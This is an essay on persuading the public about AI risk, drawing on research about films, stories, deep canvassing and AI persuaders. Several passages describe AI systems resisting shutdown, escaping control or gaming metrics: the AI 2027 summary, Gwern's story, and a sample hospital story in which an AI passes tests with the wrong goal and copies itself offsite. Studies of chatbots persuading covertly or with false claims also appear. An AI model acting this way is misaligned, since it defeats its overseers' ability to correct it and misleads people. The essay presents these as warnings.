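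If a beginner spends 100 hours on a video and 500 people watch it for four minutes each, it gets 33 hours of viewing, or 20 minutes for every hour of work. 80,000 Hours got about 3,100 hours of viewing for every hour its staff put into the *AI 2027* video. A two-hour conversation with a friend gets an hour of somebody's full attention for every hour of work, three times the beginner's rate. The beginner may improve, and the video stays online, but somebody who dislikes editing has little reason to start making videos.

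Advertising won't pay for it either. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, reported earning about $4 per 1,000 views on a 10-minute video and $7 on a 40-minute one, so 10,000 views would earn about $40 to $70. Very short clips earn 10 to 100 times less per view.

Short clips are still the cheapest way to find an audience. Trazzi began posting to TikTok almost daily in June 2025, mostly using extracts from other people's interviews, and one clip got 1.4 million views. About 11,000 of those viewers, fewer than one in a hundred, followed him. He was already an experienced interviewer and film-maker, so a beginner who posts every day for three months may never have a clip like that. The clips also depend on someone else having said something worth repeating, and anyone posting them should ask permission and keep enough context to be fair to the speaker.

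A few beginners may find paid help. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* announced a three-month, full-time programme for 20 people at a community space in San Francisco. The rationale was that each dollar spent on such videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. That figure comes from channels that had already found an audience, so 20 new creators would probably get less viewing per dollar on average, though one big success could make up for the rest.

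For someone with a small audience, Siliconversations is a more useful model than the *AI 2027* video. A creator whose video reaches 400 people can ask them to do one specific thing and count how many do it. At the rate Siliconversations achieved, ten of them would write to their representatives.

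## Whether fiction and scenarios persuade

The *AI 2027* video attracted its audience by telling a story, and many people who worry about AI hope that fiction can persuade those who would never listen to an argument. Experiments on other subjects show that stories change minds a little, though perhaps no more than a plain message with the same content. Studies of two disaster films suggest that viewers can become more worried without doing much about it.

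### How a story might change someone's mind

If Ruth, the retired nurse, picks up a leaflet warning that AI could escape human control, she knows it is meant to persuade her and may look for objections. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) describes a common theory that stories may avoid this because absorbed readers don't notice the attempt to persuade them, so they don't argue back. Readers may also trust a character they have come to like. A story also gives them something to picture, which could make a remote danger more believable.

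Psychologists call this absorption "transportation" and often measure it with a scale that Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published in 2000. Readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, for example on whether they could picture the events, whether their minds wandered and whether they wanted to know the ending. The theory predicts that a reader who averages 6 will have changed her views more than one who averages 3. That pattern wouldn't prove the theory, though, because people may more easily become absorbed in a story whose message they already accept.

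Oschatz and Marker pooled 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-story message. Straight afterwards, stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations, but people's absorption in the story, known as transportation, accounted for only about 0.01 of that 0.14. This estimate is rough because only about half the experiments measured absorption. Still, it suggests that absorption isn't the main reason stories persuade people.

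### The average effect

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled earlier experiments with 7,376 people and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that fit its message. In an experiment with two groups of equal size, this correlation corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), a newer analysis of experiments on films, television and radio, found a smaller effect. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories changed people's responses by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. The average was 0.32 in laboratories but 0.11 in field experiments, where people watch or listen in more natural conditions. An effect of 0.11 would raise the share of concerned people in an audience from 50%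 to about 54%, but the true effect in the field could be zero.

Campaigners who want voters to give AI a higher priority can learn little from this, because only four of the experiments measured priorities and their combined result was inconclusive. The effects seemed to last, though they declined in nearly all the experiments that measured opinion both early and late. The average effect was 0.20 standard deviations in experiments that measured opinion after a delay and 0.27 in those that measured it at once, but these were mostly different experiments.

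Rahmani and colleagues also compared stories with non-story messages containing the same information. Stories did slightly better on average, but the difference could be due to chance. The team suggests that stories may help mainly because more people choose to watch them, including people who would avoid a lecture. None of the experiments tested this, because researchers chose what each participant watched.

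Stories may also suit some purposes better than others. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a review of health messages, found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more, while stories changed intentions more. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025) found that stories in environmental campaigns raised both people's sense of risk and their intention to act. So someone who wants Ruth to understand why an AI might resist shutdown should probably give her a plain explanation as well as a novel.

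It is less clear whether prose works as well as film. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* found a significant effect for audio and video but not for print. In Oschatz and Marker's analysis, however, when each was compared with non-story messages, printed stories did at least as well as recorded ones. Most of this research is about health or prejudice. Among the experiments in the list that accompanies *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment*, those closest to AI catastrophe used clips from the pandemic film *Contagion*, the German post-apocalyptic film *Hell*, and *The Hunger Games*.

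### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports a survey of households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, nuclear war was more on people's minds, and they felt more helpless about it. They thought they were less likely to survive one, had less desire to survive, and were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

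Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak think the publicity affected everyone, which is plausible after weeks of controversy. But the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks three days after the broadcast, which may explain some of the change.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, found that the film didn't transform opinions about nuclear weapons or start a new protest movement. They ran national telephone surveys before and after the film on the night of the broadcast, and looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, the ABC network, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. The one surprise was that support for President Reagan rose, although many anti-nuclear campaigners had hoped the film would discredit his arms policy.

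*Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes similar results. A George Washington University poll found that support for freezing nuclear arsenals was the same after the film as before. Support had little room to grow, since up to eight in ten Americans had backed a freeze in 1982. Viewers also interpreted the film according to their existing beliefs. One couple who supported nuclear deterrence called it propaganda, while a couple who wanted a freeze called it a slap in the face for complacent people. The hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls, although commentators had expected panic.

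The film was more useful to people who were already organised. More than 500 people attended a candlelit vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, where much of the story takes place. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' anti-nuclear group, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Overpeck concludes that the film encouraged popular action but didn't change policy or opinion on a freeze. According to a master's thesis by Powell, Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982, and war seemed no more imminent to them after the film.

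Reagan may have been the most important viewer. David Craig, who wrote a book arguing that the film helped end the Cold War, said in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) that fiction could reach more people than news programmes about the arms race. Reagan wrote that the film left him "greatly depressed", and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union abolishing a class of nuclear missiles. But Overpeck finds no immediate change in Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan sped up research on missile defence and still insisted on putting new missiles in Europe. By 1987 the Soviet Union also had a new leader, so it's hard to say how much of the treaty is due to the film.

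### *The Day After Tomorrow*

*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film, shows climate change shutting down ocean currents and causing a new ice age within days. In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) surveyed 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, just before and just after they saw the film. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, or about 0.2 standard deviations. But viewers' estimate of how likely they were to experience climate change in their lifetimes fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale, and some seem to have decided that the film was science fiction.

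When asked what they would do, 44% of viewers said they would try to do more than they already did, but fewer than 3% said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government. A month later, Lowe and colleagues held discussions with 11 of the viewers. One reported recycling more, and another said the feelings fade as daily life goes on. Some wished the film had suggested what to do. Eleven volunteers can't represent the whole audience, but their comments fit the survey, in which the easiest actions were by far the most popular.

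When asked what had caused the sudden change in the film, 83% of the viewers surveyed chose fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic, which they remembered because it drives the plot. Only 30% chose greenhouse gases, even though these are the part of the story that people could do something about.

Leiserowitz's essay *The Day After Tomorrow*, named after the film, reports national surveys in the United States in which 83% of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. He found an effect even after adjusting for demographic and political differences, but people who are interested in the climate may be more likely to buy a ticket. About a tenth of Americans saw the film in cinemas, so even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised concern across the country by only about one point.

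*Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), which reports the surveys in more detail, found that many Americans, whether or not they had seen the film, were concerned about global warming, but fewer actively worried about it. This may be why people told pollsters they were concerned but gave the issue a low priority, as many Americans now do with AI.

### Is nuclear war a fair comparison?

The surveys found little sign that *The Day After* changed opinion on policy, even though its audience could easily picture the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues assume that it did when they doubt that a film about AI could repeat its success. Their reason is that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima or remembered the Second World War, and AI has caused nothing similar.

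*The Day After Tomorrow* is a closer comparison for AI in one way, because nobody had lived through a sudden ice age. Its viewers became more concerned about climate change but less convinced that it would reach them. Trippenbach and colleagues would expect the same from a film about an AI takeover. But a storyteller has more to teach when the subject is unfamiliar. Most Americans had formed a view on a nuclear freeze by 1983, whereas Ruth may never have heard why a developer could lose control of an AI.

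A film about AI also has to explain why a computer program would resist the people running it, whereas a film about nuclear war can assume viewers know why missiles kill people. Without that explanation, many viewers will assume that the program has become conscious and hates the people running it.

### Stories that explain the danger

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*. It describes, month by month, a race between a fictional American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. Researchers find evidence that one system, Agent-4, is working against them, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the company keeps using Agent-4 and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows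 down and people keep control, though very few of them hold the power.

The scenario illustrates most of the core argument. Agent-4 acquires its goals in training. Nobody at OpenBrain writes in a harmful one, and the developers can't easily check what goals it has. The plot doesn't need a villain, because the committee members know about the danger but are afraid of losing the race.

The scenario's form probably helped it spread. Dates gave readers something specific to argue about, and the committee's decision turned an abstract problem into a scene. Video makers could retell it because it already had a plot, and the version by 80,000 Hours drew millions of views. But nobody appears to have tested which of these features mattered, or whether the scenario persuades people better than an essay would. The dates also have a drawback, because a reader who thinks 2027 is too early may reject the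 reasoning about control too.

In *Writing Doom* (2024), a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd, a team of television writers has to make superintelligence the villain of its next series, and a newcomer who knows about machine learning explains how that might work. Her colleagues raise objections that many viewers would share, such as why a machine would want to hurt anyone and why people couldn't just turn it off. The answers they get are about the machine's goals rather than malice. The film won a $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and had about half a million views by autumn 2025. Because the characters argue with each other, viewers hear a reply to each objection, unlike readers of the counterarguments in the AI Impacts survey, who saw no replies.

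Prose writers reached some of these ideas much earlier. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots follow an instruction to serve people and guard them from harm so thoroughly that they forbid anything risky. Their inventor can't change the instruction because he made the system tamper-proof. The story shows how a machine could take control from people without hating them. It is dated in one respect, because the inventor writes the robots' goal himself, whereas today's developers train their systems.

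Gwern Branwen's "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022) covers that missing step. In the story, an ordinary training run produces a system that learns to seek its reward and escapes because people might interfere. Branwen links many of the details to research papers. The story is full of technical terms, so it would suit a programmer better than Ruth, who could read Williamson's in an evening.

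### The *Terminator* problem

Most people's idea of an AI takeover comes from famous stories. Trippenbach and colleagues mention *The Matrix*, *The Terminator*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina*, which help audiences imagine losing control of AI but also make it look like a fight between heroes and killer robots. Participants in the Engagious focus groups brought up such films themselves. Familiar films therefore help people recall the danger, but may also make them more likely to dismiss it.

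There is more evidence that people remember the films than that the films lead them to dismiss the danger. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 study, hardly anyone who rejected the extinction statement said the danger was science fiction, though some may have thought so. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on the television series *Black Mirror* as evidence that popular fiction influences how people discuss technology, but how people discuss technology doesn't show whether they believe the danger is real. Researchers could test whether the films affect that belief by showing half of a group clips from *The Terminator* before everyone reads the same article about AI risk.

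Until somebody does that, a speaker doesn't have to avoid the film. In the *Terminator* series, the military system Skynet attacks after its operators try to shut it down. That part resembles the real argument, but the sudden self-awareness and metal skeletons do not. If Ruth mentions the film, her friend can tell her which part researchers take seriously.

### Writing oneself into the story

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people write stories about themselves. Their AI system asks participants about their lives, writes an opening scene in which some future risk has become real for them, and suggests short continuations as they type, which they can accept or ignore. Writing takes six or seven minutes.

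In the first experiment, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training them. In the second, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned other people to read an expert-written story on the same subject, or to use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences between groups, measured in standard deviations.

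| Experiment | Outcome | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding (1,007 people) | How close the risk felt | +0.36 | +0.80 |
| | Support for science funding | +0.16 | +0.10, possibly none |
| Satellite security (894 people) | How close the risk felt | +0.38 | +0.90 |
| | Support for satellite security | +0.54 | +0.67 |

The risk felt closer in both experiments, by almost the same amount, but policy views changed much more on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because fewer people had firm opinions about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites, and people who knew little about science funding changed their views more than those who knew a lot. The researchers also asked different policy questions in the two experiments, which might explain some of the gap. In both,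 they questioned participants straight after the task, so it is unknown whether the effects lasted, and nobody checked whether participants took any action.

People's sense of how close the risk was predicted their policy views better than their absorption in the story did. This fits the weak result for transportation in Oschatz and Marker's analysis. Making a danger relevant to Ruth's life may therefore matter more than absorbing her in the story.

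AI risk falls between science funding and satellites as a topic. It is constantly in the news and many people already have opinions about it, as with science funding. But few people know how developers could lose control of an AI, just as few had thought about satellites. Many participants in the second experiment were surprised by how much of their day depended on satellites, including card payments. A story about losing control of AI could reveal similar connections, for example in a hospital or a bank. Extinction is harder to write about this way, because no one would be left whose daily life the story could follow.

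Some participants found the 14-month wait hard to believe, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so involved in their own predicament that they overlooked the policy behind it. Somebody who writes about losing their job to AI could likewise become absorbed in the loss and never ask who controls the system.

A teacher or group organiser could try the exercise with pen and paper. The results didn't depend on how much AI-written text participants accepted, so the AI's suggestions may not be essential, but Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't test a version without them.

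### Advice for a writer

Viewers at the cinema in Norwich remembered the cause that drove the plot. The clearest lesson is that a writer who wants readers to understand the argument about AI should make each step an event in the story, instead of having a scientist explain it in a speech.

Suppose Ruth's friend writes a short story about a hospital that tells an AI to shorten its waiting list. The AI passes every test because the managers check only the length of the list. A nurse then notices that patients who miss one phone call disappear from the list. She asks the managers to switch the AI off, but it has already copied itself to computers outside the hospital, because it can't shorten the list once it is off. Anyone who can retell this plot can explain why a system might pass its tests with the wrong goal, and why it might resist shutdown.

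The story can leave out dates, robots and conscious machines, which would give sceptical readers something to reject. But it needs to link the nurse's problem to the larger danger, or readers might conclude only that hospitals should keep better lists. Her brother, for example, could work for a company that is using the same training methods to build a far more capable system, with no outside inspector.

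A story that ends frighteningly should still give its characters, and so its readers, something to do. *The Day After* left people less confident that they could help prevent a war, and some viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* wanted suggestions for what they could do. The nurse could take what she has found to her representative, and a note after the story could name a real bill that readers can ask their own representatives to support.

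That note should also identify which parts are invented. Stories can keep persuading people even after they learn that the events were false, according to research listed in the notes to Luttrell's podcast *Opinion Science*. A writer who makes up an incident therefore can't rely on a later correction to undo its effect.

Leiserowitz found that traffic to websites about global warming was higher from 10 days before *The Day After Tomorrow* came out until 19 days after. Some organisations launched their pages only on the release date and missed the early interest. This suggests that someone planning a screening or a book launch should have the reading list, the discussion evening and the request to representatives ready at least two weeks beforehand.

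## Conversation, online forums and local groups

Many campaigners think that a frightening story about AI matters less than the conversations it may prompt between friends. Wiblin wants people to speak up for this reason. Field experiments show that a good conversation, even with a stranger, can change opinions for months. But the average effect is small, and some kinds of conversation have no detectable effect.

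### From the media to a trusted neighbour

The idea that conversation influences people more than broadcasting does goes back to a study of the 1940 American presidential election. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly during the campaign. When asked about their recent exposure to the campaign, voters mentioned political discussions more often than radio or print. Some people, whom the team called opinion leaders, followed the news closely and talked about it with others. The team proposed a two-step flow of influence, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders and from them to everyone else.

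Opinion leaders don't have to be famous. Ruth, the retired nurse, is one if her neighbours ask her what to make of health stories in the newspaper. If she hears a podcast about AI and tells six of them about it, the podcast's figures include only her, but seven people have heard the subject discussed. On this view, conversations spread what people learn from videos, so viewer minutes measure only part of a video's effect.

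Later researchers found that the flow is less simple, because many people get important news straight from the media and opinion leaders also influence each other. The 1940 voters may also have remembered conversations better than headlines, regardless of which affected them more.

Experiments on ordinary political campaigning suggest that talking to people isn't enough by itself to persuade them. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined earlier studies with nine field experiments of their own. According to a summary by PoliSciData, they estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidates Americans chose in general elections.

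### Long conversations at the door

After Californians voted to ban gay marriage in 2008, campaigners from the Los Angeles LGBT Center visited the neighbourhoods where they had lost by the most and asked people why. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, reports that none of their ideas about persuasion worked until they began telling personal stories and asking voters for theirs. This approach became deep canvassing, in which a canvasser has a long conversation with someone, asks for their opinion, listens without judging, and exchanges stories.

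The first study of the method, published in *Science* in 2014, was fraudulent. It reported that a short talk with a gay canvasser had a lasting effect on views about gay marriage. Broockman and Kalla tried to repeat the study and found problems with the paper. *Science* retracted it after its first author admitted to falsifying some of the details, according to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016). Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment in Miami and published all their data. Canvassers talked to some voters about transgender people and to others about recycling. The conversations about transgender people lasted about ten minutes and reduced prejudice.

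Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tested which part of the method mattered. In the autumn of 2018, canvassers in Tennessee and California visited voters who had joined a seemingly unrelated series of surveys. They reached 2,374 people, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to three groups. The first group had a full conversation about unauthorised immigrants. The canvasser told a story about an immigrant, asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion, and then gave arguments. The second group heard the arguments without the exchange of stories. The third chatted briefly about something else, for comparison.

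| Conversation | Average length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Stories and arguments | 11 minutes | 0.08 standard deviations |
| Arguments only | 5 minutes | 0.02, possibly none |

The full conversation still had an effect about four and a half months later. The figure of 0.08 includes people who opened the door and soon closed it. Among those who started the conversation, the effect was about 0.12, enough to raise support for a policy from 50% to about 55%. The full version also took twice as long, so the extra time could have helped. But in a second experiment, on prejudice against transgender people, Kalla and Broockman found no advantage for longer conversations. In a third, canvassers exchanged stories by phone, and the effect was half as large.

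The full conversation at the door had effects of 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, about the same as the 0.11 that Rahmani and colleagues found for films and programmes in field experiments. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different subjects, but it doesn't support the claim that a conversation changes each person's mind more than a broadcast does. The experiments better support the claim that a conversation's effect can last.

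*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) found that a canvasser's story was just as persuasive without good, non-judgemental listening. In ten-minute video calls with 1,485 Americans, the researchers randomly chose whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practised this kind of listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the effect was still there five weeks later. Participants did think better of the good listeners.

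The founder of the Los Angeles project told The Assembly that voters called back months later remembered what they had said themselves and that the canvassers had been nice, but not the canvasser's story. Yet Kalla says the canvasser's story matters most. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) also found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about someone else's experience. Perhaps people forget the story but keep the opinion it gave them.

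Canvassers don't need to resemble the people they talk to. In the experiments reported in *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024), sharing a voter's race added only 0.007 standard deviations to the persuasive effect, which is indistinguishable from zero, and sharing an age or gender made no meaningful difference. Of the academics and campaigners surveyed for the paper, 80% expected a canvasser of the voter's own race to be more persuasive.

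A 2018 deep canvassing experiment on abortion in Maine didn't clearly change policy views, though people became more willing to say they would act, for example by writing to Congress. That might still interest AI campaigners, whose listeners are often worried but inactive. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports that, a week after conversations about jails, support for locking up fewer people had increased, but that the effect was limited after people heard a counter-message and after six months. The counter-message result is relevant to AI because anyone persuaded that AI is dangerous will also hear from people who disagree.

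The work is also slow. In 2024 a North Carolina group knocked on 114,000 doors and had about 14,500 conversations, or about one for every eight doors. One canvasser who had worked almost full time for about four months estimated that she had changed about 20 people's views.

No one appears to have published an experiment on deep canvassing about extinction from AI. Most of the method's successes have been in reducing prejudice, where canvassers can tell stories about people whom voters can imagine meeting. They can't do the same for an AI takeover, because no one has lived through one. Energy policy is closer to AI risk in this respect. Future of Good's *Deep canvassing* reports that more than 40% of citizens increased their support for renewable energy during a campaign in Trail, a small town in British Columbia, and that the council then voted unanimously to switch to green energy by 2050.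 But some of those people might have changed their minds without a visit.

### What the conversation guides recommend

Three organisations offer advice to people who want to talk about AI risk. The simplest guide, the Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, suggests starting from the wish for technology that works as intended, and saying "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "alignment". ControlAI offers comparisons with bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors, along with quotations from scientists and the heads of AI companies. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* mainly explains why people find the danger hard to discuss, believe and act on.

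All three see jargon as an obstacle and want listeners to leave with some hope or something to do. Research supports some of their advice better than the rest:

| Advice | Guides | What studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Start with what the listener cares about | Center for AI Safety, ControlAI | Deep canvassers did something similar, but the experiments didn't test this step separately. |
| Say how you came to worry | Center for AI Safety | Stories worked on immigration when arguments alone didn't. |
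| Listen first | Center for AI Safety, ControlAI | Listeners made a better impression but were no more persuasive. |
| Quote experts and company heads | ControlAI | Expert opinion did worst of the eleven arguments that AI Impacts tested. |
| Offer hope | All three | In Johanna's experiment, a hopeful article was more credible than a fearful one but raised concern less. |

Listening is still worthwhile, because Ruth's friend can't answer an objection without hearing it, and a friend who makes a good impression can bring the subject up again. The advice to quote company heads is harder to defend. ControlAI's sample reply to a sceptic is that the people building AI are worried themselves. That doesn't address whatever the sceptic doubts, and conservatives in the Engagious groups weren't convinced by such warnings.

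PauseAI asks its readers to be patient with people who dismiss the danger, and attributes their disbelief to denial, discomfort and the habit of expecting life to go on as normal. Some people probably do react that way, but the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project studied the question for a median of 80 hours and stayed sceptical. A speaker who treats every objection as a way of coping with fear has little reason to answer it and won't notice if it is right.

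The guides also go out of date. The Center for AI Safety cites the US AI Safety Institute's testing of major models before release as a hopeful sign, but the government dropped "safety" from the institute's name in 2025. A listener who looks it up may wonder whether other claims are outdated too.

### An answer to a sceptical friend

Someone who tells a friend they are worried about AI may hear that people have been predicting the end of the world for centuries and have always been wrong. PauseAI lists this among the reasons people dismiss the danger, and it is a fair objection.

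"You're right," Ruth says, "and that's why I don't trust anyone who says they know it will happen. But if one of those predictions had come true, we wouldn't be sitting here, so I think we have to look at the reasons for this one." Tom asks what they are. She tells him that managers once judged her ward on how fast the nurses answered call bells, and some nurses started switching off the bell and leaving before helping the patient. "The figures looked wonderful," she says. "Companies train AI by scoring it too, and they can't reliably check what goals it has ended up with. We could sort out a ward, but I'm not sure we could sort out an AI that was cleverer than all of us."

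Tom thinks the engineers would notice in time. "They might," Ruth says. "Some people who know far more than me think so. What would you want to see before you let an AI run the hospital?"

Ruth admits that Tom's objection is partly right. A long run of false alarms is a good reason to ask for evidence, although it doesn't show that the next alarm is false. Her story shows how a system can score well while doing the wrong thing, and it comes from her own work, so she doesn't have to pretend to be an expert. The story is only an analogy, and she leaves open whether engineers would catch the problem. Tom can answer her last question without first agreeing that AI might kill everyone.

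Conversations with strangers may need to be shorter. One volunteer project's outreach playbook tells people who staff stalls or hand out leaflets not to debate. It advises them to tell sceptics that their doubts are reasonable and that the volunteers only want people to know the issue exists. That is enough to raise awareness, but Tom would learn very little from it.

### How people first heard of effective altruism

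Another way to compare conversation with media is to ask a movement's members how they first heard of it. Researchers have done this for years with effective altruism, a movement close to AI safety. Sleegers and Moss report in *EA Survey 2022* that 22.6% of respondents first heard of it from someone they knew. The next most common sources were the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (13.5%) and books, articles and blog posts (13.1%).

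For a while, podcasts introduced almost as many people to effective altruism as personal contacts did. Among people who joined the movement in 2020, 15.2% had first heard of it on a podcast and 17.1% from a personal contact, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*. In the 2022 survey, Sam Harris's show accounted for 62.6% of the podcasts that respondents named.

In the latest wave, from 2024, personal contact was still the most common source at 17.9%, but 80,000 Hours had risen to 15.8%. Among the most recent joiners, about a quarter had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, and podcasts had become less important. A popular website can therefore rival personal contact as a way for people to first hear of the movement.

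These surveys include only people who joined, so they can't show which channel brings in the largest share of the people it reaches. Suppose 100 members first heard from a friend and 100 from a podcast. The survey would show a tie, even if the friends had talked to 1,000 people and the podcast had a million listeners, which would make someone who heard from a friend 1,000 times as likely to join. The categories also overlap, because some friends recommended the 80,000 Hours website, which is another example of the two-step flow.

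Effective altruists are also very unlike the general public. Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*, a survey of about 5,600 US adults in early 2025, found that 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but estimated that only 1–2% really had. What attracted this small group may not attract Tom. A comparable survey of PauseAI's members would be a better guide for campaigners, but none appears to be public.

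### What forums and local groups add

On a forum, a correction can appear directly under the mistake, whereas most people who see a mistake in a widely watched video will never see a correction. After Sleegers and Moss published their 2022 results, one reader asked whether some were circular, because the survey's definition of a highly engaged member mentioned going to conferences, and the results showed that conferences mattered most to highly engaged members. Moss replied with older data showing that about 45% of highly engaged people had never been to the main conference. Another reader asked which podcasts people meant, and Sleegers went back to the answers and counted them. People whose YouTube channels Abramovitch and Chen ranked gave that ranking similar scrutiny.

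Groups can also keep people involved. In the 2022 survey, 44.0% of respondents said personal contact with other members had been important for getting involved, and 36.8% said the same of a group. Highly engaged members gave each answer especially often, though people who are already keen are also more likely to join a group.

Telling volunteers that their work is effective may not make them do more of it. *Political activists are not driven by instrumental motives* reports two field experiments in which researchers gave activists reasons to think that canvassing persuades voters or helps a political career. The activists believed them but canvassed no more than before. The study suggests that people canvass mainly to express their beliefs. If that is also true of AI campaigners, a group may keep its volunteers better with good company and a chance to speak than with statistics about its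 impact.

Third, a group can offer people a next step. Neighbours United, which ran the campaign in Trail, had 1,842 deep canvassing conversations there and in nearby Cranbrook, then tested how to get supporters to do something more demanding. It found that posting them a letter was an effective way to bring them to a community event. Someone who gives a talk on AI could likewise collect addresses and invite people to a reading group or a meeting with their representative.

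The same closeness causes problems. PauseAI admits that reading LessWrong "can feel like reading a foreign language", because many posts assume that readers know the field's mathematics and vocabulary. Newcomers who have to keep asking what words mean may not come back. PauseAI also acknowledges that the jargon and intensity make the field easier to dismiss as a cult.

A group that grows through its members' friends also tends to attract people similar to those already in it. Podcasts and blogs do this too, and 87% of the effective altruists who came through Sam Harris's podcast were men. In the discussion of the 2022 survey, someone from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to charity, wrote that people who mainly want to give sometimes feel that the wider community isn't for them. An AI group whose members all write software could unintentionally put off a nurse in the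 same way.

Social pressure is harder to see. The preference cascade that campaigners hope for can also work against doubters. Suppose four of ten members privately think extinction is unlikely, but each would say so only if somebody else did first. All four stay quiet, and each concludes that the other nine are convinced. PauseAI's account of disbelief as denial could make this worse, because a member who voices a doubt may be told they are avoiding the truth. As a simple precaution, everyone can anonymously write down an estimate of the risk and their best objection before the discussion, and someone can read them all out.

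### When the persuader is an AI

By 2026, AI had outperformed professional canvassers at raising money by text chat. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with people at changing opinions and raising money. For the fundraising test, they hired 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. Participants chatted with a canvasser or an AI, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. When the researchers offered participants another bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

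The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas champion debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, didn't significantly improve the debaters' results, so rehearsing with a chatbot may not make Ruth much more persuasive.

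The persuaders who made the most factual claims changed opinions most, and those who relied on stories or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. This seems to contradict the experiments on deep canvassing. One likely reason is that people may resist arguments more when they concern a disliked group than when they concern an ordinary policy. AI risk is more like an ordinary policy question in that respect, so facts might work better on Tom than they did on voters discussing immigration. But false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and listeners could hardly tell them apart. A campaigner who copies the AI's method of making many claims could persuade Tom and leave him misinformed.

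Other studies disagree about whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven AI models in experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which reports two experiments from May 2024 with about 1,800 people each, found that talking with an AI was not much more persuasive than reading a single generic message. Those experiments used older models, which may explain part of the difference.

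An AI might also have an advantage with people who dislike being lectured. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person. However, everyone in Hackenburg and colleagues' study was texting with a stranger. The researchers note that messages between friends can be unusually effective, and that an AI may not have the same advantage over someone the listener knows and trusts. Nobody has compared a chatbot with a friend talking in person.

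Persuading people also depends on actually having the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted what they were discussing. After eight weeks, this moved support by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance. A single open conversation moved it by 21 points, but the researchers measured that effect straight afterwards, before it had time to fade.

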